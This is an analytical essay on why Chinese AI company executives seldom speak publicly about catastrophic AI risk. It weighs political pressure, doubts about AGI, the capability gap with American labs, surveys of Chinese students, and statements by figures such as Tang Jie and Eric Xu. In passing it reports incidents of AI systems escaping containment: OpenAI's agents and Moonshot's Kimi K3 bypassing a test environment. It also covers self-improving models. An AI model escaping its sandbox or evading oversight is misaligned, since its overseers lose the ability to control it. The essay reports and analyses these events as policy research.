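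Political pressure may also have made executives more modest in how they talk. Afra Wang recalls that Alibaba used to make grand promises, such as making business easy all over the world. The government then punished Jack Ma's companies and fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion. Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, got into trouble for posting a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as criticism of the state. Many founders became afraid of saying the wrong thing, she writes, and retreated into technical jargon or silence. On this account, executives' apparent focus on business rather than humanity's future is partly a habit left over from the crackdown.

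That habit may be weakening, since Wu gave his speech without any reported punishment and repeated its themes at a government-organised conference. But his vision was entirely optimistic, so its reception doesn't show that a pessimistic one would be as welcome.

Xi's instruction that the industry should "prioritize practical application" pushes companies in the same direction. In *Mandate of AI*, Afra Wang argues that the state defines the future in China and that the AI industry is one of the state's instruments. On a trip in 2025, she saw an ordinary air conditioner with a DeepSeek label and a "smart mirror" that checked whether people had applied sunscreen evenly. She thought products like these used AI as a gimmick to satisfy policy directives and funding requirements.

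But the state created only part of this culture. Alibaba and Meituan were competing for customers long before the AI+ plan, and American export controls did much to push companies towards cheap, efficient models. Amazon's leaders also talk mainly about what AI can do for customers, without any order from the US government. The Chinese state probably strengthened an existing tendency, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no Chinese AI industry free of state influence to compare it with.

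If the state helped create this culture, politics can keep executives quiet about catastrophe even when none of them is hiding a worry. An executive who has been rewarded for winning users for ten years may never have thought hard about extinction. That executive isn't self-censoring, because there is no private view to hold back. Yaqiu Wang's phrase "control, not consent" doesn't quite fit such a person, who may sincerely agree with priorities that the state helped to choose. Greater freedom of speech would not make this executive more likely to warn of catastrophe.

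Different incentives might lead executives to say more about loss of control. If regional leaders were judged on whether local labs tested their models for it, company heads would soon start talking about it. Xi's warning in July 2026 does not seem to have changed the incentives so far. At the conference where Xi gave the warning, Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities and that they treated safety mainly as complying with the rules. The government has set percentage targets and deadlines for AI adoption, while its guidance on loss of control consists mostly of speeches and voluntary frameworks.

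The labs' growing sales abroad could help separate the influence of customers from that of the state. If Chinese executives mainly talk about what customers care about, those selling to foreign banks and governments should start discussing catastrophic risk when these buyers ask about it. If they mainly follow Beijing's priorities, foreign customers should have little effect on what executives say at home.

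## Do Chinese executives doubt the danger, or think it far off?

Liang Wenfeng may say nothing about the danger of self-improving AI because it doesn't frighten him. Executives could be unworried because they think AGI is hype, or because they expect AGI but not superintelligence. They could also accept that AI may become dangerous but think Chinese models are too far behind American ones to be dangerous yet.

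To change their minds, executives who think AGI is hype would need to see machines do most human intellectual work, and those who doubt superintelligence would need to see AI improve itself quickly. Those who think it is too early to worry only need to see Chinese models keep getting better, so they will probably be the first to speak up.

### Is AGI hype?

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) documents that many prominent people in China think the AI boom is overblown. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said in April 2025 that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were overhyped and still far from real production tools. Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, complained that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. Most of these sceptics are academics or officials.

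Robin Li of Baidu is the only one of them who heads one of the nine companies. In November 2023 he said that developing one foundation model after another was "a tremendous waste of social resources". He wanted developers to build applications on a small number of large models, and Baidu had such a model to offer, so the remark is weak evidence of his view of AGI. He addressed AGI more directly in May 2024, when he told a technology conference in Paris that it was more than ten years away and that he feared AI was improving too slowly. He was describing AGI as distant rather than dismissing it as hype.

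The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a "growing—if self-serving" argument among Chinese technologists, officials and researchers that large language models are not the best route to an AI-enabled future. The argument is convenient because China is short of the chips needed to train these models. But people who doubt language models may still believe in AGI. In April 2025 Song-Chun Zhu called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance", yet he directs a state-backed programme to build AGI by other means.

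The belief that AGI is hype explains little about the younger companies, though some people who talk about AGI may not believe in it. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, where the joke is that it is "all about bubbles", and says that AGI is just a business buzzword in such settings. What companies do with their money is better evidence than their vocabulary. On 9 July 2026 Zhipu placed new shares worth HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), and it plans to spend all the proceeds by the end of 2027. Two days later an internal letter set out four priorities for the next two years, including complete self-training, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). A company might use a fashionable word to raise that much money, but DeepSeek has also turned down chances to earn more from consumers in order to work on AGI.

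### AGI without superintelligence

Jacques Thibodeau, who posts on LessWrong as jacquesthibs, wrote in November 2026 that he had the impression Chinese AI companies were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". He means that they take human-level AI seriously, but not artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable. He suspects this affects how they think about risk, and adds that the range of acceptable opinion can shift quickly, as it has begun to in the West.

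His evidence is Zhipu's plan for a self-training model and the view of Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, that self-improvement is "a very plain idea". Both suggest that the companies take AGI seriously, since a model that can do AI research can do some of the hardest intellectual work. They are weaker evidence that the companies don't expect superintelligence, because Americans expect it to arrive mainly through self-improvement.

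Someone can believe that AI will improve itself without expecting superintelligence, if they think each round of improvement makes the next one harder. Suppose a model has an ability score of 100 and its first redesign of itself adds 10 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the score never passes 120. If each adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, the score reaches about 360 after ten rounds and keeps rising faster. An engineer who expects the first pattern could reasonably see self-improvement as an ordinary way to save researchers' time and not find it especially alarming.

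The path to AGI through robotics, which Qian describes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, could be slow. If robots have to gather new data before every redesign, each round of self-improvement could take months instead of hours, giving people more time to notice a problem and intervene.

The Chinese business press has also published doubts about a sudden leap. Yicai Global's August 2026 column *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* says that many obstacles remain between AGI and superintelligence. In TMTPost's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分*, published a month later, a scholar called talk of recursive self-improvement partly hype. The article introduced the scholar as someone who wasn't panicking while everyone else worried about losing control. Neither piece shows what executives think, but executives can easily find such doubts.

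Alibaba is the clearest exception to Thibodeau's generalisation. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported that a giant screen displayed the words "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" during Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence in September 2025. Liang's "singularity" is hard to distinguish from the American idea. Wu and Liang seem unworried because they expect AI to surpass people but not to be dangerous, a reason Thibodeau's phrase leaves out.

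His phrase describes Tencent better. Perhaps it also describes Zhipu better, although Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has also said that self-improvement creates new risks for human oversight (Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*).

### Eric Xu's argument

On 17 September 2026, five days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Huawei's Eric Xu made the most explicit statement that Chinese models are too weak to reveal the danger. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he said the main American developers have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive risks Chinese developers cannot. He said Chinese developers may therefore need to speed up "to the level that they could also feel the risks".

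Zilan Qian, who wrote about the AGI Bar, partly agrees. She told the Wall Street Journal that progress is faster and more advanced in America, so staff at American labs may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts, as Stan reported. She has no computing equipment to sell, so she is a more disinterested source than Xu.

Huawei is the main domestic supplier of the equipment used to train AI in China, so it stands to sell more if Chinese developers go faster. That may not have been a very strong motive for Xu's call that day, since he also said that Huawei couldn't make enough equipment to meet demand. He wasn't playing down how far AI will spread, either. Huawei had just forecast that as many as 900 billion AI agents could be active by 2035, and it considers agent security a crucial technology.

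Xu's premises are reasonable. Some behaviour does appear only in more capable models, and American labs probably know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous, reaching it sooner leaves less time to prepare. Xu's conclusion that Chinese developers should speed up follows only if developers can't prepare properly for a risk until they have faced it themselves.

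Amodei made a similar assumption when he argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early, but he thinks models are now dangerous enough to justify one. Xu did not say how capable Chinese models would have to be before their developers should slow down, so it is hard to tell whether he expects them to reach that point or was giving them permission to carry on.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

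Estimates of the gap range from about three months to a year. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese AI three to 12 months behind but catching up quickly, according to a Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu (2026). Alibaba's Chi Zhang put the gap at 100 days. *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, published by openDemocracy, records an impression, formed just after a visit to Huawei, that China was about a year behind in both the technology and the excitement about it.

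Observers also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. He blamed American export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a better one.

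Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, the *Red Lines* report found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 within five to ten percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, while Xu was talking about the models that American labs keep to themselves.

Not every Chinese executive considers the gap important. In June 2026, Tencent's AI chief, Yao Shunyu, dismissed concerns about the company's lag and called AI a long-term game (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). He expected new opportunities beyond ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and treated the lag as a commercial question. Yao used to work at OpenAI, so at least one person who runs AI research in China has worked at a leading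 lab.

### Does the gap excuse silence?

The estimates allow a rough test of Xu's argument. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on 21 July 2026. Chinese models would reach a comparable level by about 29 October 2026 if they were 100 days behind, in late April 2027 if nine months behind, and in July 2027 if 12 months behind. Even on the longest estimate, Chinese developers would have only a year in which they could use the gap as a reason not to worry about this kind of incident.

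They had less time than that. Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a closed test environment in Britain in August 2026, a month before Xu spoke. So at least one Chinese company had a chance to see the kind of behaviour that Xu thought might be visible only in America. Xu doesn't run Moonshot, and may not have known about the test or thought it serious.

The gap is also little reassurance about misuse. The *Red Lines* report says DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%. An older Chinese model could therefore already be capable enough in virology to raise concern, even if it was well behind the American frontier.

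People can also worry about a danger they have only read about. Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao both warn about loss of control, though neither runs an American lab. In the same week as Xu's remarks, OpenAI promised to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, Reuters reported. Chinese developers can read those disclosures, and the more detailed they are, the less plausible it is that only Americans can perceive the risks.

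But they have to trust what they read, and many don't. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) found Chinese technologists online dismissing Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism. She also describes Chinese political analysts searching balance sheets and polls for the real motives behind American statements. Amodei wants export controls on China, so engineers there have an obvious reason to suspect that his warnings serve another purpose. Someone this distrustful might find a minor incident in a Chinese lab more convincing than many serious ones at Anthropic.

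Americans and Chinese may also draw different conclusions from the same incident. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without such a story in mind. If Chinese executives think the same way as those leaders, they might see an escaped agent as an ordinary software security fault to fix rather than a sign of what more capable systems will do.

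### Will executives worry more as models improve?

Xu's argument predicts that Chinese executives will worry more as the gap with American developers narrows, but the gap is the wrong measure. If danger depends on how capable a model is, Chinese developers will eventually face each new danger even if they never catch up. With a constant nine-month lag, they would face it nine months after the Americans. If the lag grew from three months to nine, they would face it six months later than they otherwise would have. Concern should therefore rise as Chinese models become more capable, even while the American lead is growing.

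Executives can also argue that only the leading developers can perceive the risks, and they can go on saying so for as long as China is behind, however powerful its models become. But Xu speaks of reaching "the level" at which developers feel the risks, which suggests that he means a particular level of ability. His sincerity will be easier to judge once Chinese labs have had several incidents like OpenAI's. If Chinese executives still say then that it is too early to tell, the gap was probably an excuse.

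Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese labs expect to borrow American safety work. If so, some executives may not worry even if their own systems reach a dangerous level, because American labs would have got there first and presumably fixed the problem. This plan is risky if the Americans have found no solution or have kept theirs secret. It also stops working if a Chinese lab takes the lead, since that lab would have nobody to copy.

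The gap with American models also does not explain why some people in Chinese companies are already worried. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, when his company's models were also behind.

### What surveys can and can't show

In surveys, Chinese respondents are consistently more positive about AI than Americans, but the questions are usually not about catastrophe. The Stanford study in the table, which openDemocracy cites, measured only whether people were excited about AI.

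In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, and asked them directly about extinction. They recruited 510 students from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking through online forums open only to each university's students, and paid them small sums through WeChat.

| People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
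| KPMG: public in 47 countries | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | Yes: 69% in China, 35% in the United States |
| Stanford: public in several countries | Are you excited about AI? | Yes: 84% in China, 38% in the United States |
| 1,028 elite Chinese students | Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80% agreed, 7.5% disagreed |
| The same students | Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed |
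| The same students | Will AI eventually be more intelligent than humans? | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed |
| The same students | Should the world pause large-scale AI for at least six months? | 35% agreed, 43% disagreed |

At least 33% of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans but did not agree that it could threaten humanity's existence, since 50% expected more intelligent AI and only 17% saw such a threat. In this they were closer to Eddie Wu than to the Chinese companies Thibodeau describes.

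But about twice as many students supported a pause as thought AI could threaten human existence, so people may want caution for other reasons, such as surveillance or lost jobs. An executive might likewise support limits on AI without believing it could cause human extinction.

American adults seem more worried. In a YouGov poll with a closely related question, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. But that poll sampled the general public and used a different answer scale, so the gap between 44% and 17% can't be attributed to nationality alone. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and natural disasters. AI also ranked last in an American survey with a nearly identical question.

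Surveys of Chinese AI experts are older and don't include a matching group of Americans. Fu cites one by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in March 2023, in which most experts had a negative view of developing large language models. It came out before China's first AI chatbot, so many of the experts have probably changed their minds. In another survey, 76% of younger and middle-aged Chinese scholars and students in AI-related fields thought "strong AI", which included both AGI and superintelligence, was achievable. Most did not expect it before 2050.

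None of these surveys measures what executives think. A national sample would include few executives, if any, and they know more about their own models than the public does and have far more money at stake. The students are a closer match to executives, because some of them will go on to work at these companies, but they answered more than two years before OpenAI's agents escaped.

The wording of KPMG's statement is a bigger problem, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of enormous benefits could sincerely say that the benefits outweigh the risks. Amodei, who warns of a 25% chance that things go very badly, might agree too. So even if every head of a Chinese AI company agreed with the statement, that would not show that any of them had ruled out disaster.

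The openDemocracy author met successful, middle-aged Chinese technology entrepreneurs, who are closer to the executives in question and who remembered famine and the Cultural Revolution. The author concluded that such people's greatest fear about AI is a return to poverty and chaos, which could come from adopting it too slowly or too quickly. Someone with that history may find a halt to AI development more frightening than a distant and disputed risk of extinction.

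### Is doubt the safe thing to say?

An executive who worries about catastrophe but is afraid to say so could pretend to doubt the danger. Some doubts would serve this purpose better than others because they fit government policy better.

An executive who dismissed AGI as hype would be doubting something the state is paying for. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued in October 2025 that Beijing wants both wide use of AI and breakthroughs at the frontier, and that it is a mistake to think the Party is indifferent to AGI. An official text quoted in Qian's article on self-improvement calls for exploring paths towards AGI. Dismissing AGI probably wouldn't be dangerous, since a senior internet regulator has called large language models overhyped, but a frightened executive would have little reason to do it.

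Xu's position is much safer. According to Thorbecke, he told Chinese companies to keep building days after China had dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering". An executive who was privately alarmed might have said much the same. In an invented example, an unworried executive has a 40% chance of making such a remark, and a worried but cautious one has a 30% chance. An observer who initially thought Xu was 50% likely to be worried should then lower that estimate only to 43%.

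Even so, Xu allowed that Americans might be seeing something real, and admitted that Chinese developers might be too far behind to see it. It would have been safer to say that Americans were exaggerating or wanted to hold China back, so it is somewhat more likely that he meant what he said.

A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, gives a rare view of where someone in the industry feels the political limits are. Zhang reports that it went viral in September 2026. Liu wrote that AI could lead either to communism or to a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control most resources. He wrote one sentence on how communism would raise living standards, then stopped, explaining that he was worried the post would not get past the censors.

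He was less guarded about AI itself. He predicted that within a year it would probably write code as good as his own, and said he kept working only because rival companies would make him redundant anyway. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Five days later the post was still online, state-owned media had covered it sympathetically, and DeepSeek had not asked him to take it down.

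Liu worried about jobs and about who would control AI, not about AI escaping everyone's control. He said openly that he was censoring himself on the subject of communism, so he most likely didn't discuss loss of control because it wasn't on his mind. But attacking an American company is politically easy in China, and a researcher's blog is less conspicuous than a chairman's press conference.

The student survey offers similar evidence, because the students ranked surveillance as the AI risk that concerned them most, though it is a more sensitive subject in China than extinction. Some may still have held back because they gave their WeChat IDs to get paid. But students willing to name surveillance probably weren't hiding a fear of extinction from the authorities, so most of the 64% who rejected that danger probably meant it.

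## What do the executives who have spoken show?

A few people in Chinese AI companies have come close to warning about catastrophe. The most outspoken is Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, who raised the dangers of very advanced AI several times in the second half of 2026. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a call to ban superintelligence. Chen Deli of DeepSeek and Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the smaller company 01.AI, have voiced milder worries.

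### Tang Jie's letter

On 11 July 2026 Tang wrote a letter in Chinese, titled 巨浪已来 ("The great wave has arrived"), to Zhipu's staff and to "partners who care about the future of AI". The technology outlet 36Kr obtained it and published the full text (周 (2026), in *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信*). Tang announced that for two years Zhipu would focus on four things: AI that can pursue one task for months, large teams of cooperating agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance" (极致安全治理). He wrote that he most wanted to stress the last.

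He promised to build ethics, social norms and the law into the models' basic values instead of adding safeguards afterwards. He also planned to put resources on the scale of 10 billion yuan into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network reaches its decisions. He wrote that the urgency was not 杞人忧天, an idiom for groundless fear that comes from a story about a man who worried the sky would fall. Foreign companies were already holding back their best models because of the risks. He concluded that work on superintelligence had to advance together with "superalignment" (超级对齐), or keeping such systems true to human intentions.

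Tang did not mention extinction or AI escaping human control. He described American executives as warning that AI would reshape the global balance of power, which is much milder than what Dario Amodei has said. He wrote that safety becomes a condition of survival once a technology can change the course of civilisation, but he meant the survival of the technology, which people might otherwise refuse to allow.

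He didn't suggest that Zhipu should ever stop, either. He called the road to superintelligence irreversible and wrote that not reaching the summit would be failure (不登顶，就是失败). Writing ten days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, he wanted Zhipu's models to rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox, so that they could evolve faster than human engineers can work.

Jacques Thibodeau's phrase "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" fits Tang badly. Tang defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce something as original as the theory of relativity. This is a far higher standard than the average human level in Zhipu's earlier interview, and he expects AI to surpass it. He cites a Google DeepMind report in which the number of AGI systems running worldwide grows tenfold a year and reaches 100 million after five years. According to the report, they would together amount to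 a superintelligence even if none surpassed a human on its own. So at least one founder expects superintelligence and considers its safety a serious problem.

Hardly anyone treated the letter as a warning. 字母榜 read it as a plan for spending the money Zhipu had raised in a share sale two days earlier, though it added that people would have to limit AI's development once it surpassed human intelligence. The headline of TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) presented the letter as a research plan.

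Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, highlighted another passage, in which Tang argued that security comes from openness, not barriers. Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, so Tang came closer to disagreeing with the government here than in anything he wrote about safety. He was also defending Zhipu's business practice of releasing its models under a licence that lets anyone download them and use them commercially. This practice makes it harder to prevent the misuse he promised to guard against.

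### What Tang said next

Tang posted a long message on X on 17 September, according to The Paper's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026). On the same day, Huawei's Eric Xu made his case for speeding up. Tang reported that one of Zhipu's models had spent less than two weeks improving the computing system that serves it, tripling the amount of work the system could handle. He thought Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but said "the smallest loop already exists", according to Phoenix's Chinese-language report *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). People still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change.

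Tang sounded less worried in his post on X, which China blocks, than in his Chinese letter. One might expect the opposite if he had toned down the letter for fear of officials. But The Paper, a Shanghai news site, reported the post the same day, so he could hardly have expected to keep it from readers at home. He also had a reason to sound upbeat, because Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan the week before and earmarked 60% of it, about 20 billion, for self-improvement.

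Tang was talking about danger again by 2 November, when Li reported his view that self-improvement would create new risks for human oversight. A month later, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) quoted what she called a recent remark by Tang that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation to guarantee safety for "not just one country, but for all the world".

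Like Amodei, Tang singles out self-improvement, regards it as a danger to everyone and doubts that one country can deal with it alone. But in the remark that Thorbecke quotes, Tang didn't describe what might go wrong or propose that Zhipu wait for international cooperation before continuing.

It was also politically safe to say. Xi Jinping had said at WAIC in July that "international consensus" should guide AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) in the Global Times. In February, China Daily had published an argument that a country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for all humanity would take global collaboration. Thorbecke also quotes Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, as saying that no single company, industry or country could tackle AI safety alone.

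The July letter is therefore better evidence of Tang's own views than the later remark, although the remark sounds graver. Suppose a worried founder had a 50% chance of writing such a letter, and an unworried founder who wanted to reassure regulators and attract staff had a 25% chance. The letter would then raise a 50% probability that Tang was worried to 67%. If a worried founder had a 60% chance of calling for cooperation after Xi's speech, and an unworried one a 50% chance, the remark alone would raise the same 50% only to 55%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give the letter more weight.

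### Zhang Peng's signature

Zhang Peng signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, nine months before Tang's letter. This was the closest any serving leader of the nine companies described here came to acknowledging the risk of catastrophe. The statement was written in English for a global audience, and its preamble listed human extinction among the concerns about superintelligence. Zhang was not new to the subject, since Zhipu had signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

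Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, less than three months after Zhang signed. By June its market value had passed HK$1 trillion, nearly three times Baidu's, according to 周. Regulators could have stopped the listing, as they had stopped Ant Group's, but they evidently did not consider his signature a reason to do so. They may not have noticed it, since a name on a foreign petition attracts much less attention than a speech in Shanghai.

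Zhang signed a statement supporting a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Tang's goal of developing it and making it safe at the same time. Zhang may have changed his mind, lost an argument inside the company or signed to show general support for safety. Sam Altman also signed a statement about extinction and went on building more powerful models, so such a contradiction doesn't prove that the signer was insincere.

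### Chen Deli and Kai-Fu Lee

Chen Deli is a researcher, not an executive, but he spoke for DeepSeek at the Wuzhen conference in November 2025, where he predicted that AI would take over all work. He gave a serious warning about jobs, not about extinction or loss of control. DeepSeek rarely appears in public, so it had probably thought about what he would say. Seven months after the conference, a state AI fund invested in the company.

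Other staff had by then written about more extreme dangers. Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba contributed to an article in the American journal *Science* with the lead drafters of two proposals for a Chinese AI law. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, they acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from misuse of open models and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They also urged Chinese developers to be more open about their safety measures.

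DeepSeek and Alibaba evidently allow some staff to write about extreme risks, while their leaders avoid the subject. The leaders may have left it to specialists, as the heads of large companies do with many technical matters. But they could equally be acting out of caution, since officials would pay more attention to Liang Wenfeng than to a policy specialist writing in English with well-connected legal scholars.

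Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, spoke up before any of the others. He had previously been more concerned with deepfakes and bias, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). In late November 2023, four months after launching his AI startup, he proposed that at least one-fifth of AI researchers should work on safety. The article discussed this proposal in the context of fears that people could lose control of AGI, and presented it as a sign that industry leaders were beginning to take safety seriously. But it did not report any prediction of disaster by Lee himself.

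Lee's company was still free to work on the subject almost two years later. In September 2025, 01.AI and two universities released a paper on automated ways to find safety failures in AI search agents. Concordia AI lists it among several Chinese safety papers.

Other Chinese executives have had a chance to warn about AI catastrophe and have not done so. Robin Li of Baidu, for example, worried in 2024 that AI was improving too slowly. In September 2026 the Shanghai business outlet Yicai covered the American debate about extinction at length (吕 (2026), in *末日警告还是恐惧营销？*). It reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. It also reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, thought most people might die if the industry failed to coordinate.

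Fan Yuan, chairman of the Chinese cybersecurity company DBAPPSecurity, told the reporter that he agreed with Jensen Huang, who had called the risks a market opportunity and no reason to pause. The dangers Fan listed were interrupted business, lost assets and safety accidents. His company sells protection against such problems, so it was natural for him to name them. He was speaking for an article full of other people's predictions of extinction, which makes it less likely that he thought the subject was off limits.

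### Do people say more after they leave?

Zhang Ya-Qin was the president of Baidu until 2019 and now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University. In May 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and that November, when Lee made his proposal, he called for companies to devote 10% of their capital to AI risks. His position appears to contrast with that of Robin Li, who still runs Baidu and wants AI to improve faster.

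The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Zhang left Baidu three years before ChatGPT came out. If he said little about extinction while he was there, the reason may be that far fewer people were discussing it then. He also became an academic, and Chinese academics who worry about AI often say so. Leaving a company can free people to speak, but it also changes whom they talk to and what they think about. Lee's case shows that a founder could make a similar demand about resources while running an AI company, though Lee did not endorse a warning of extinction in doing so.

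Zhang Hongjiang used to run the software company Kingsoft and is now a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* reported on 29 September 2026 that he found the growth in AI's capabilities frightening and thought the world was spending far too little on keeping AI under control. He wanted developers to put more effort into testing their models, "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities".

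That is close to asking for a slowdown, which Chinese state media had attacked Amodei for proposing two weeks earlier. Yicai published it anyway. It probably helped that Zhang Hongjiang was talking about the whole world and didn't single out China or any Chinese company. He also doesn't run an AI laboratory that would have to follow his advice.

Both former executives sound more worried than most of the serving ones, as we would expect if political constraints keep serving executives quiet. But two people are too few to establish a pattern. Journalists also seek out former executives who have something to say about AI safety, so those who gave it no further thought after leaving don't appear in these articles.

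A former employee's account of what a company had forbidden its staff to say would be much more useful. In Yicai's article, Vishal Maini, who used to work on communications and policy at Google DeepMind, said the laboratory had not let staff publicly discuss the possibility of human extinction. Its media training taught researchers to steer such questions towards "Terminator"-style scaremongering. He said the company later relaxed this policy. So a Western company that worried about extinction still kept its researchers quiet, without any order from a government. A similar account from a former Moonshot or Alibaba employee could show whether the company's leaders were privately worried, and whom they were afraid of upsetting.

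### Did executives speak up after July 2026?

Xi's speech at WAIC in mid-July 2026 made it politically safer than ever for executives to speak about AI catastrophe. If fear had been the main reason worried executives stayed quiet, more of them should have spoken afterwards, and in graver terms. The table compares the main statements by people in AI companies with the official ones from the same months.

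| Date | Officials | People in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | Lee asks for a fifth of researchers to work on safety |
| September to November 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Zhang Peng signs the superintelligence statement; Chen Deli warns about the end of work |
| Early July 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents, published in May, are the latest official text | Tang's letter makes safety one of Zhipu's four priorities |
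| Mid-July 2026 | Xi says AI must always remain under human control | |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0; essay by the minister of state security | Xu says Chinese developers may need to speed up; Tang announces a small self-improvement loop |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* warns of a threat to human survival; Xi and Trump discuss AI | Tang speaks of risks to human oversight and the need for cooperation |

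Tang wrote his letter about a week before Xi spoke, so he was not responding to the speech. In the passage on urgency, the only outside developments he mentioned were models that foreign companies had withheld and warnings from those companies' leaders. That makes it somewhat more likely that he was reacting to the technology rather than to a signal from Beijing. He may still have known what to expect from the speech, since officials and companies prepare for WAIC months ahead.

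Two serving leaders in the table spoke about these risks after July. Tang, who had already raised the subject, became more specific about self-improvement after the speech. Xu conceded that the Americans might be seeing real risks, but he used the subject to argue for going faster. Neither went as far as Zhang Peng had in October 2025.

The record so far seems to fit either the hypothetical group of 20 executives in which only two were worried and no one new spoke up when speaking became safer, or a mixture in which fear silenced only a few. It doesn't look like a group of frightened people who had just been given permission to talk.

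Officials also now give stronger warnings than the executives do. Until 2025, a Chinese executive who mentioned extinction would have gone further than most official texts. The Party journal *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival on 16 November 2026, four days before Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs). Tang's remarks are milder than that warning, and a founder could now say something considerably more alarming than Tang did without going beyond *Qiushi*. But by early December executives had had less than three weeks to respond to the article, so their silence about it means little yet.

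The test has other weaknesses. Speaking out still carried some risk after July. In September, state media and the foreign ministry attacked the American call for a slowdown, which might have deterred an executive who had been ready to speak in August. Worried executives may also be waiting for others to speak first, as people do in Timur Kuran's model of hidden opinion, and four and a half months is a short time for them to start speaking.

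July was also the month OpenAI's agents escaped. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its measures of risk from frontier models had risen severalfold, and Zhipu then built its own small self-improvement loop. So even if many executives had started talking about danger that autumn, they might simply have been more worried. Fu Jie, a safety researcher in Hong Kong, had told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that researchers might come to feel a tangible threat as models became more intelligent.

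Before July, company people seem to have spoken around the same time as officials, but this could easily be a coincidence. Officials made at least nine notable statements about losing control of AI or international AI risks between July 2023 and November 2026. The months of those statements and the two months after each cover 22 of the 41 months in that period. Lee, Zhang Peng, Chen Deli and Tang, in his letter, all spoke during those 22 months. If each had picked a month at random, all four would have done so about 8% of the time. That seems to suggest that executives wait for officials, but the result depends on counting two months after each statement. If only one month is counted, just Lee and Zhang Peng spoke within the covered months, which is about what chance would produce.

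### How much can so few cases prove?

Lee, Zhang Peng, Chen Deli and Tang all worked for AI companies when they spoke, and none has suffered any visible punishment. Zhipu went public and raised more money, a state fund backed DeepSeek, and 01.AI kept publishing safety research. This is good evidence against the idea that the authorities punish anyone in the industry who raises grave risks.

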